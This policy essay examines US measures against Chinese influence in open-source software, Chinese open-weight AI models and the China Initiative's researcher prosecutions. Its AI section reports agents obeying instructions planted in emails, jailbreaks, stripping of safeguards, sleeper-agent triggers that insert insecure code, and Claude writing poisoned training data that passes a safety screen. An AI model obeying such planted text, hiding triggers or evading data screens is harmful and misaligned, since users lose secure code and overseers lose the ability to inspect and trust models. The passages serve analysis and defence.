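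Cybersecurity Dive raises the related concern that Chinese law could force companies' employees to tell Beijing about software flaws before anyone fixes them. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used on millions of servers, and privately told the American foundation that publishes it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for failing to inform it promptly. The case supports Cotton's view that Beijing takes an interest in its companies' open-source work, but it also shows a Chinese contributor helping everyone else. Tracking contributions would not prevent early disclosure to Beijing, because an engineer in China can find a flaw in code that an American wrote.

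The National Cyber Director's office did not immediately comment on the letter, and Cairncross does not seem to have answered it publicly before his departure was reported in November 2026. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was due to replace him temporarily, according to *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026). Hunted Labs alerted her Pentagon office to fast-glob, so she may take more interest.

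Congress had not passed a general law on open-source security either. A bill introduced in 2023 failed to advance in the Senate, according to CyberScoop's *Senate Intel chair urges national cyber director to safeguard against open-source software*. In May 2026 Cotton's committee approved an intelligence bill that he said includes "barring purchases from adversaries like China" (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). A ban on purchases would not obviously cover free software, which an agency can download without buying it.

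### Finding out where a contributor lives

Developers can make up the city, employer and email address on their public profiles. Anchore adds that people can easily disguise the location of their internet connection, and that many widely used projects give no location. Hunted Labs could identify the maintainers of fast-glob and easyjson as Russian because they had never concealed it.

Even a genuine email address is weak evidence of a contributor's nationality. Microsoft's *33 malicious npm packages abuse dependency confusion profile developer environments* (2026) reports that in May 2026 someone published dozens of malicious JavaScript packages from three accounts with Yandex addresses. The packages had the same names as companies' internal software, so that automated tools might download them by mistake. The attacker may have been Russian, or may have opened Russian mailboxes to look Russian.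 Microsoft could recognise the packages as malicious from what they did, without knowing the attacker's nationality.

The best argument for government tracking is that the American government has better information than a volunteer project. An intelligence agency might connect an account to a known military unit or notice that one person runs several accounts. This is a good reason to investigate accounts that behave suspiciously, but a weaker reason to track everyone in a country, as rough arithmetic suggests. Suppose that a million developers in Russia and China contribute to public projects and that a hundred of them secretly work for a spy service. A complete list would contain one agent for every 10,000 names. If half the agents claimed to live elsewhere, a list based on stated location would contain about one in 20,000.

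An analyst with a list of Russian and Chinese contributors would have to narrow it by asking who can publish important software and whose recent changes look unusual. Those questions are just as useful for developers in Canada, and an analyst can ask them without the list.

Screening contributors by nationality also misses open sabotage by people from friendly countries. In March 2022 the American maintainer of node-ipc, a JavaScript package, added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus. Krebs on Security (2022) described this and milder protests against the invasion of Ukraine, as well as a Russian effort to track the affected packages. Russian officials could cite the episode to argue for tracking American contributors, and it is a clearer case of deliberate harm than any in Cotton's letter.

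### Coercion without bad intent

Malinochkin told Nextgov/FCW that he had started fast-glob before joining Yandex, that maintaining it was never part of his job and that nobody had asked him to manipulate it. There is no reason to doubt him, but his past honesty would not protect his users if Russia's security service threatened his family next year. This risk of coercion is the strongest argument for identity-based rules. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, accepted that Malinochkin "might be totally fine" but pointed out that he was still subject to "a legal framework that's not in his control". Barnes is now a president of an investment firm with a stake in Hunted Labs, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

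The Pentagon had a similar reason for barring Microsoft's engineers in China from its cloud systems. A maintainer has less direct access than those engineers did, because a new release is public and users can refuse it. In practice many JavaScript projects accept minor updates automatically, so a harmful version of fast-glob could reach a great many computers before anyone looked at it. (Its latest version dates from January 2025, according to Snyk's *fast-glob*, so users have had plenty of time to inspect this one.)

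A maintainer's exposure to coercion therefore matters most when they can publish alone to people who update automatically. Removing either condition helps a great deal. The Pentagon could stay on a fixed version and review updates before adopting them, as Kubernetes does, or pay for a second maintainer in another country who must approve every release. A second maintainer would also make Malinochkin safer, since there is less point in threatening someone who cannot publish alone. Hayden Smith, a co-founder of Hunted Labs, said that relying on a single maintainer would be "extremely risky" even without the geopolitics.

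A maintainer's location is still useful for deciding what to check first. If the Pentagon depends on two similar packages with one maintainer each, and can review only one this month, it should probably start with the one whose maintainer is in Moscow.

### Divided projects and hidden origins

The Linux removals took away the only maintainer of several drivers, according to another LWN comment, *projects are left without maintainers* (alison, 2024). The kernel can cope with this for a few Russian drivers. Removing Chinese developers would be harder to cope with because, as the same commenter noted, they make major contributions to many parts of the kernel.

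Open-source licences allow excluded developers to copy the code and continue separately. After the removals, Russia's digital ministry talked of building its own Linux community with countries willing to cooperate. Suppose China did the same, and two years later an engineer in Shenzhen fixed a flaw in code that both versions shared. Americans could copy the fix, but someone would have to notice it, check that it was safe and adapt it to the American version, which would have diverged by then. In the meantime, attackers could learn of the flaw from the published fix and exploit it on American servers.

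Defenders of Cotton's proposal can fairly answer that tracking people does not exclude them, and that Linux has carried on without the Russians. But Linux lost only eleven maintainers, and tracking might itself lead some developers to leave or hide where they live. The Linux Foundation describes a "common pattern" in which a project blocks a sanctioned company's developer and then receives the same patch from another account, sometimes an anonymous one. The project may have known it was dealing with an engineer at a Russian chipmaker, but now has to guess who sent the patch. Such evasion can give investigators leads, but honest developers who only want their bug fixed will do it too, which makes spies harder to identify.

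### Government records of people who publish code

American courts have treated source code as speech since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict the publication of encryption software. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute expressly authorises the records or they are part of authorised law enforcement. Most developers in Russia and China have neither protection. But since the government cannot reliably tell where contributors live, any records it kept on these developers would also include Americans, probably with a disproportionate number of Chinese Americans and immigrants. They have some reason to fear how officials would use such records, because the Justice Department's China Initiative led to failed prosecutions of scientists.

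The records could also endanger people abroad. In 2015 the Chinese developer of Shadowsocks, a tool for getting round internet censorship, removed its code from GitHub after the police visited him. This is a documented case of the coercion Barnes worries about, although the police wanted the software removed, not backdoored. Developers of such tools often depend on pseudonyms. If the Chinese police stole an American database linking those pseudonyms to real people, it could help them identify the developers.

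Supporters of tracking can reply that an open-source project's history is already public, so the Pentagon should be able to examine it like anyone else. Companies such as Hunted Labs already sell analysis of who controls the software. The concern is more about what an agency adds to the public history, such as travel and visa records, and whether it uses the result to decide who may enter the country or get a job.

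The government could get most of the benefit of tracking contributors by keeping records on packages instead of people. Nelson (2026) argues in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that software ecosystems are strategic infrastructure that national-security risk assessments barely cover. An inventory could fill part of that gap by recording which packages federal systems use, how many people can publish each one, whether updates install automatically and how quickly the government could replace it. For the few packages that score badly, officials could ask the maintainers where they live, explain why they are asking and offer help. In 2022 such an inventory would have flagged xz because it relied on one overworked volunteer, regardless of which country Jia Tan claimed to come from.

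## Chinese open-weight models in American companies

American companies have put Chinese open-weight models into customer service and coding tools, mostly because the models are cheap and work well. Nobody can check a model by reading its weights, which are billions of numbers that mean little individually, the way someone who distrusts the Russian maintainer of fast-glob can read its code. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, compared the adoption of Chinese models to the spread of Huawei equipment and asked for bans in government and sensitive infrastructure.

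### What the chairmen found

According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation began in April 2026 and examined three companies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) is the best summary of what the companies disclosed.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which run on servers in the United States. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting any on which it spent at least $5,000 for computing. That is a small sum for a company of its size, so the 25 probably include some modest experiments.

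Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model Composer 2 on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the base model. A programmer at an American bank could therefore have used a model built on a Chinese one without knowing it.

The chairmen also report that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading public repository. Downloads measure use only roughly, because one company's automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while another company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. But based on the three companies' own accounts, the use is almost certainly substantial.

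The report makes twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver.
- Create a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product.
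- Test Chinese models systematically.
- Build an American open-weight alternative.

### Risks on a Chinese server and on one's own

A company that sends its customers' messages to a server in China faces very different risks from one that downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Virginia, but officials often speak of "Chinese AI" as one danger.

| Risk | Using a Chinese-hosted service | Running the weights on one's own machines |
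|---|---|---|
| Beijing obtains users' data | Serious | Mostly disappears |
| Censored or slanted answers | Present | Remains, but retraining can reduce it |
| Weak safeguards | Present | Remains, but the user can add filters |
| Hidden behaviour | Present, and the developer can change the model at any time | Remains, but the model no longer changes |
| Loss of supply | The developer can cut off access | The user keeps the current version but may not get the next |

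For ordinary users, the main concern is DeepSeek's website and app, which the House Select Committee called a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering" in 2025, as CyberScoop reported. Downloaded weights cannot send data anywhere on their own, because they are just a file of numbers. However, some model files come with program code, which can contain malware. A company can avoid this risk by refusing files that include code. A company may also connect a model to email or the web so that it can act as an agent, and the model could then send data out. The company can deal with this by limiting which addresses the agent can reach.

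### What American government tests measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the main official tester. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the American models solved over 20 percent more of the software and cybersecurity tasks.

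The security results were worse. CAISI gave agents a task and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read, such as an email telling the agent to hand over a password. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey as agents running on the American models. When CAISI used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models echoed inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

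CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so a company that hosts DeepSeek itself would have the same problems. But careless training would explain the first two results as well as malice would. The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", so the numbers are a better guide than the press release. The models are also now more than a year old.

Later evaluations show that censorship varies by model and by language. NIST found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. If Airbnb used such a model, an American asking about a refund in English would probably never notice the censorship, but a host in Taipei asking a political question in Chinese might. Retraining can reduce the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version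 of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions China censors.

The models have also become much more capable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put that model about eight months behind the frontier in April. Another test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. According to NIST (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on it and beat GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at such work as of June. GLM-5.2 came from Zhipu, a company already under American export restrictions. By the time of the chairmen's report, a newer Zhipu model had taken the lead.

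The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the new Zhipu model builds complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity, although their example implies a five-month lag. More worryingly, testers removed the model's safeguards for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

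This is a good reason to fear the model's release, but it does little to justify stopping American companies from using it, because criminals can download the weights whether or not Airbnb uses the model. The same objection applies to the chairmen's example from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks in September and October with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Nothing in the chairmen's account suggests that the banks had used DeepSeek themselves, so banning them from using it would have made no difference.

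### Why testing cannot rule out a hidden trigger

A model can behave well until its input contains a particular phrase, date or topic. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A tester who does not know the trigger has to find it, and there are too many possibilities to try. Models read text in fragments called tokens. If a model knows 100,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of five, there are

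100,000^5 = 10^25 candidates.

Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 300 billion years. Testers can narrow the search, for example by looking for unusual activity inside the model, but no known method is sure to find every trigger. Passing a test therefore shows only that a model behaved well on the prompts tried.

Inspecting the training data would not settle the question either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

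Clarke and colleagues (November 2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that poisoned data that did little by itself could create a hidden trigger once they added clean, contrasting data. One plausible explanation is that the contrast teaches the model when to misbehave. If a model is trained only on examples that pair a certain phrase with bad code, it doesn't learn to link the two, because the phrase is always present. Once good code without the phrase is added, the phrase predicts which code will be bad. An inspector who tested only the suspicious part of the data could therefore pass it as harmless.

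Both experiments show that an inspector could miss deliberate poisoning, but they used small models that the researchers poisoned themselves, so they don't show that anyone has done this to a leading model. For most open-weight models, an inspector would lack the full account of the training data needed to begin. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none came with one.

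All of this also applies to American weights. A disgruntled employee in California could plant a trigger, and so could an outsider whose poisoned web pages ended up in the training data. The argument for being more suspicious of Chinese models is that a government can compel the developer, as George Barnes said about fast-glob. That is reasonable, but nobody has publicly identified a deliberate trigger in a leading Chinese model.

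The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that a DeepSeek model wrote code with serious security flaws about 19 percent of the time, and about 27 percent of the time when told that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the increase was more likely to be a side effect of political training than sabotage, though the code would be equally insecure in either case.

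Since testing cannot settle whether a model is safe, a company should limit the damage a bad one could do. Airbnb's call summaries are fairly safe because an employee can check them against the original call. A model that writes code for a power company is much more dangerous, and someone should review its code whichever country the model comes from. The chairmen are right to single out high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, where even a small chance of a hidden trigger is hard to accept.

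### How hard it would be to switch

The comparison with Huawei is mainly about dependence. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to trace than network equipment because a company can rename a model and build it into other products. The Cursor case supports this view.

DoorDash's evidence gives less support to the argument about the cost of removal. The company said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. A company that replaces a model usually has to redo its customisation and testing, which is expensive but far quicker than physically rebuilding a phone network.

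American companies depend more on future releases of Chinese models than on the ones they already have. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Airbnb could keep using its current Qwen models, but they would fall behind competitors' models within months. This is a realistic worry because some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither the licence terms nor such restrictions would do much harm to a company that can switch to another model within a few weeks.

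### Existing bans and pending bills

Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. In December 2025, President Trump signed a defence law requiring the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems.

The Department of Homeland Security later issued an order covering civilian agencies, under the 2018 law on excluding risky suppliers. The order is dated 24 July 2026 and was published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", but can ask for exceptions. The order does not apply to national-security systems, and private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US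 orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it does not cover Qwen, Kimi or Zhipu's models, even though the chairmen are now most worried about a Zhipu model. Its wording on third-party products is also hard to apply. Many developers have trained models on DeepSeek's published outputs, and an agency may struggle to tell whether the order covers an American product built on one of those models.

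A broader bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would have the government list AI from China and other adversaries and bar agencies from using it, with exceptions for research and testing. Introduced in June 2025, it had not become law by November 2026, when the chairmen were still recommending a government-wide ban. Another bill, to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, was advancing in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

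Purchasing rules can also exclude more than their drafters intend. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has proposed a standard contract clause on AI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the clause might shut out open-source AI (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

### Published weights and free speech

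If a government agency refuses to buy a model, everyone else can still use it, but a law against publishing or downloading a model would have to comply with the First Amendment. Trial and appeals courts developed most of the relevant law in cases about people who wanted to post software online.

In the 1990s the government required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) a third appeals court upheld an order against posting code that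 unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that the code was speech but allowed the government to restrict what the code did when someone ran it.

No appeals court seems to have decided whether model weights are speech. The case for treating them as speech is weaker than it is for source code, since nobody reads weights to learn how a program works. Still, researchers publish, study and modify them, and people use them to produce text, including text about politics. I expect courts to give weights some protection but allow restrictions aimed at a specific, well-documented danger.

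The First Amendment problem remains even when the weights come from China. Foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive what those foreigners publish. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision to uphold the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect data on 170 million American users. That reasoning would probably support a ban on DeepSeek's own app, but it would do little to support a ban on downloaded weights, which send no data to China. For those, the government would have to rely on the risk of hidden triggers, of which it has no confirmed example,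 or on slanted answers. Slanted answers would be the weakest argument in court, because judges would have to approve a ban on a point of view.

The executive branch would also have difficulty acting without a new law, because the Commerce Department's power over technology from foreign adversaries rests on an emergency-powers statute that exempts "informational materials". In 2020 two federal courts blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, partly because of that exemption.

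The Trump administration considered limiting open-weight models in July 2026. According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea, and OpenAI and Google signed it after initially not doing so. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. All of these companies had money at stake, since open models need Nvidia's chips and compete with Anthropic's products. Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, says Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

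### Price and the American alternative

A ban on private use of Chinese open-weight models would be expensive for the companies that have switched to them. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs drove the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June 2026, when it was spending $1.50 to deliver each dollar of service. Its margin became positive again after it built a model on Kimi K3.

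A Chinese model can cost more per finished task than an American one if it needs more words or more attempts. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more than American models of similar ability. But companies can measure this for themselves, and many have chosen Chinese models after doing so.

The chairmen reply that the prices are artificial. They say Chinese developers run heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing and, according to federal investigators, gained some of their abilities by distilling American models. If so, American developers who follow the rules are at an unfair disadvantage. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, adds that China's open models have a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage", according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. One reason it gives is that factories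 using the models generate data for improving the next ones. But this data helps only if it reaches the developer, and Airbnb's conversations stay on American servers.

A ban on Chinese models would force many companies to either pay more for a closed model or use a worse open one. In the ranking that the chairmen consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Their proposal to build a better American model is the most useful in the report, because it would reduce the use of Chinese models without forbidding anyone to download them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests a legal safe harbour to encourage American developers to publish their weights.

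But anyone could strip the safeguards from an American open-weight model too. If it were good enough to replace Zhipu's, it would probably also be good enough to help a hacker, and being American would not reduce the harm to the hacker's victims. A government that pays for such a model should at least have CAISI test it with the safeguards removed before anyone publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

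## The China Initiative and the vetting of researchers

A scientist whom the government wrongly suspects of working for China can lose a laboratory and a career before a court hears any evidence, whereas a company that gives up a Chinese model can usually replace it within months. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, put several scientists in this position. It is the best-documented attempt to apply counterintelligence to researchers, and it is relevant again because officials are expanding the vetting of scientists and some in Congress want to revive the programme.

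### What the programme was for

The Attorney General gave the initiative ten goals, listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021). Most concerned trade-secret theft, foreign investment, telecommunications suppliers and unregistered lobbying for Beijing, and had little to do with universities. But one was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers whom China might co-opt into passing on technology.

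Passing on unclassified research is often legal, so prosecutors mostly charged academics with fraud or false statements instead. A scientist who applies for a federal grant has to list other jobs and funding so that the agency can check whether someone else is already paying for the work, whether the applicant has time to do it, and whether a foreign institution has a claim on the results. Prosecutors who could not show that a professor had spied could still allege that the professor had hidden a Chinese job.

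### Counting the cases

The department never published a complete list of cases, so totals vary by source. Reporters at MIT Technology Review built the fullest database. By December 2021 it contained 77 cases and at least 150 defendants, according to The Daily Northwestern (2025). *Criminalizing China to Criminalizing the Chinese* (Yu, 2024) gives the number of individuals as 148. The reporters found that about 88 percent of the individuals were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. About 30 percent of the cases concerned academics' undisclosed ties.

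About three-quarters of the cases had not led to a conviction, but many were still pending, and some defendants were hackers in China whom the police had little hope of arresting.

The university cases are a fairer test, since most of those defendants lived in the United States. The department brought 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions in nearly three years and won four convictions, according to its statistics in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump's anti-spy 'China Initiative' is unraveling* (2021). The government presented no evidence of espionage or theft in any of the four, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. The same statistics show 16 prosecutions outside universities for economic espionage or trade-secret theft, with four convictions or guilty pleas by then. The FBI said at the time that it had about 2,000 open investigations of economic espionage with links to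 the Chinese government.

The department's public list of successes looks better, partly because it includes cases that predate the initiative. The most impressive is the conviction of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, for trying to steal trade secrets. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, seven months before the initiative began, so prosecutors evidently did not need it to catch him.

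The legal scholar Andrew Kim collected 253 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2021 and inferred the ethnicity of the 384 individual defendants from their names, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*. An earlier study, *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, found that 17 percent of defendants were of Chinese descent from 1997 to 2009, and 52 percent afterwards. The increase does not prove bias, because theft for China may have increased too. More worryingly, MIT Technology Review reported that defendants of Chinese heritage were significantly less likely to be convicted, as one would expect if prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence.

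Kim also found that just under half of all defendants allegedly stole for China's benefit, whereas the department said that about 80 percent of its economic-espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 80 percent covers only theft meant to help a foreign government. For trade-secret theft in general, the department claimed "at least some nexus to China" in around 60 percent of cases, a looser standard than Kim's.

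### Gang Chen and Anming Hu

In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Energy Department funded his research, and prosecutors accused him of hiding Chinese contracts, appointments and awards from it. He spent nearly a year on leave, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed.

A year after the arrest, an Energy Department official told prosecutors that Chen had not been required to disclose any of the affiliations, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*. Prosecutors could have established this before arresting him. After hearing from the official, they told the court they could "no longer meet" their burden of proof, as Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022) recounts, and a judge dismissed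 the case on 20 January 2022.

Anming Hu, of the University of Tennessee, was suspected of espionage, but prosecutors charged him only with fraud and false statements over a teaching position at a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and the judge declared a mistrial in June 2021, according to WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists*. A judge acquitted Hu of all charges that September, as China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported.

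Other cases narrowed to a single false statement. The government dropped 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an engineer at the University of Arkansas, who admitted making one false statement to the FBI. A jury convicted the Kansas chemist Franklin Tao of fraud, but the judge overturned that verdict because prosecutors had not shown a scheme to deprive the funding agencies or the university of anything (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*). An appeals court threw out Tao's remaining conviction, for a false statement, in 2024.

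Undisclosed ties were poor evidence of spying. To convict someone of lying on a grant form, prosecutors must prove that the rules required the information, that the applicant deliberately left it out, and that the omission could have affected the agency's decision. Each is hard to prove when the rules are vague, and proving all three still doesn't show that any technology reached China.

### The government's case

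Some researchers did steal, including Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who worked at a hospital in Ohio. They pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal research on childhood diseases and sell it in China. Li Chen received benefits from the Chinese government in return. The Justice Department also won convictions for theft from companies.

Some researchers also concealed a great deal. A rheumatology professor in Ohio went to prison for 37 months for making false statements in a research-fraud scheme and had to repay more than $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of tax offences and of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese programme for recruiting foreign scientists.

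The government had also neglected its own disclosure rules for years. According to Michael Shannon, a former government investigator quoted in Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025), universities had to collect researchers' disclosures, but nobody checked whether they were true. Shannon, whose company sells risk assessments, estimates that 95 percent of federally funded researchers have international connections and that 75 to 80 percent of those have failed to report something. He thinks 3 to 5 percent of the omissions are deliberate.

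If Shannon is roughly right, agencies did need to start checking, but his figures are also a good argument against starting with arrests. An omission is weak evidence of bad intent when most researchers have left something out and nobody has ever objected.

The best case for the initiative may be deterrence, which conviction rates do not measure. In 2020 prosecutors charged visiting Chinese researchers with hiding military ties on their visa applications. They dropped five of the cases the next year, but according to Inside Higher Ed, the government says more than 1,000 researchers affiliated with the Chinese military left the country soon after the charges. That would be a much larger effect than a handful of convictions, but the total does not show how many of the researchers were collecting anything sensitive.

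Matthew Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative on 23 February 2022. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases, but that grouping them under the name of one country had created a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He promised that his division would supervise academic cases and weigh evidence of intent, the importance of any omission from a researcher's disclosures, and its connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old disclosures would be less likely to face prosecution.

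### How scientists responded

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire*. Of these researchers, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying, and 84 percent of that group feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. This last result is the survey's most useful because it connects the harm to the disclosure cases, not just to a hostile atmosphere.

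Xie and colleagues warn that their results, including the 61 percent, probably exaggerate the harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest, and had no national list from which to draw a random sample. Almost as many respondents felt unsafe because of anti-Asian violence (65 percent) as because of government investigations (67 percent). People also think about leaving far more often than they leave. In a 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, about 75 percent of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, of all origins, were considering leaving, according to RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

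The published version of the study also counted departures, by looking for people with Chinese surnames who first published from an American institution and later from a foreign one. There were 900 such moves in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75 percent increase after 2018, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Reverse Brain Drain?*. If the 75 percent is measured from 2018, about 1,500 people left that year. That would mean departures grew by about 7 percent a year before the initiative and 20 percent a year during it. At the earlier rate, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did.

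The initiative probably doesn't account for all 800. The same three years included the pandemic, new visa restrictions on Chinese graduate students with military links, and rising research budgets in China. The count has no comparison group, such as Indian scientists, that might separate these causes. The 2022 version of the study, which counted only moves to China, also suggests a more gradual increase. Among junior researchers, these moves were already at four to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018, and had reached five to six times that level in most fields by 2021.

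In AI, few leading researchers of Chinese origin left American institutions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 top researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to China, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). The bigger change is that a larger share of Chinese-educated researchers now stay in China. About 30 percent of the Chinese-educated authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were still in China in 2019, compared with 68 percent in 2025, according to an *Economist* tally cited by C4ISRNET. Fear of prosecution may have kept some of them at home, but so may visa trouble and the growth of Chinese AI companies.

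*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) makes a weaker argument, based on 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent in the United States. About half had been professors for seven years or less, which the study treats as a sign that older colleagues had left. But the group had been growing by about 10 percent a year, fast enough to nearly double in seven years, so about half its members would be recent arrivals even if nobody had left.

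### Output and funding

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on scientific output. It studies the NIH's own inquiries into undisclosed foreign funding, which began in August 2018 and had reached at least 214 scientists by July 2021. The inquiries overlapped with the China Initiative, so the results probably reflect both.

Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. Citations per scientist fell in both groups after 2018 because newer papers have had less time to collect them. After adjusting for ethnicity and earlier productivity, the researchers put the first group's additional decline at about 10 percent. The number of papers fell by only about 2 percent.

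This comparison removes the effects of anything that hit both groups equally, including most of the pandemic. It doesn't remove the effects of China's unusually strict pandemic rules, which would have hurt people with Chinese partners more. Jia and colleagues point out that the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and that it was larger in fields that relied heavily on NIH money and on work with China. Some of the missing citations might have come from Chinese colleagues, so the quality of the research may have fallen by less than 10 percent.

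*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison across science and engineering. It matches 6,926 scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar ones who had not. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. Many changed topics, as Gang Chen did when he moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Changing topics helped senior scientists recover funding, but did not clearly help junior scientists or those of Asian descent.

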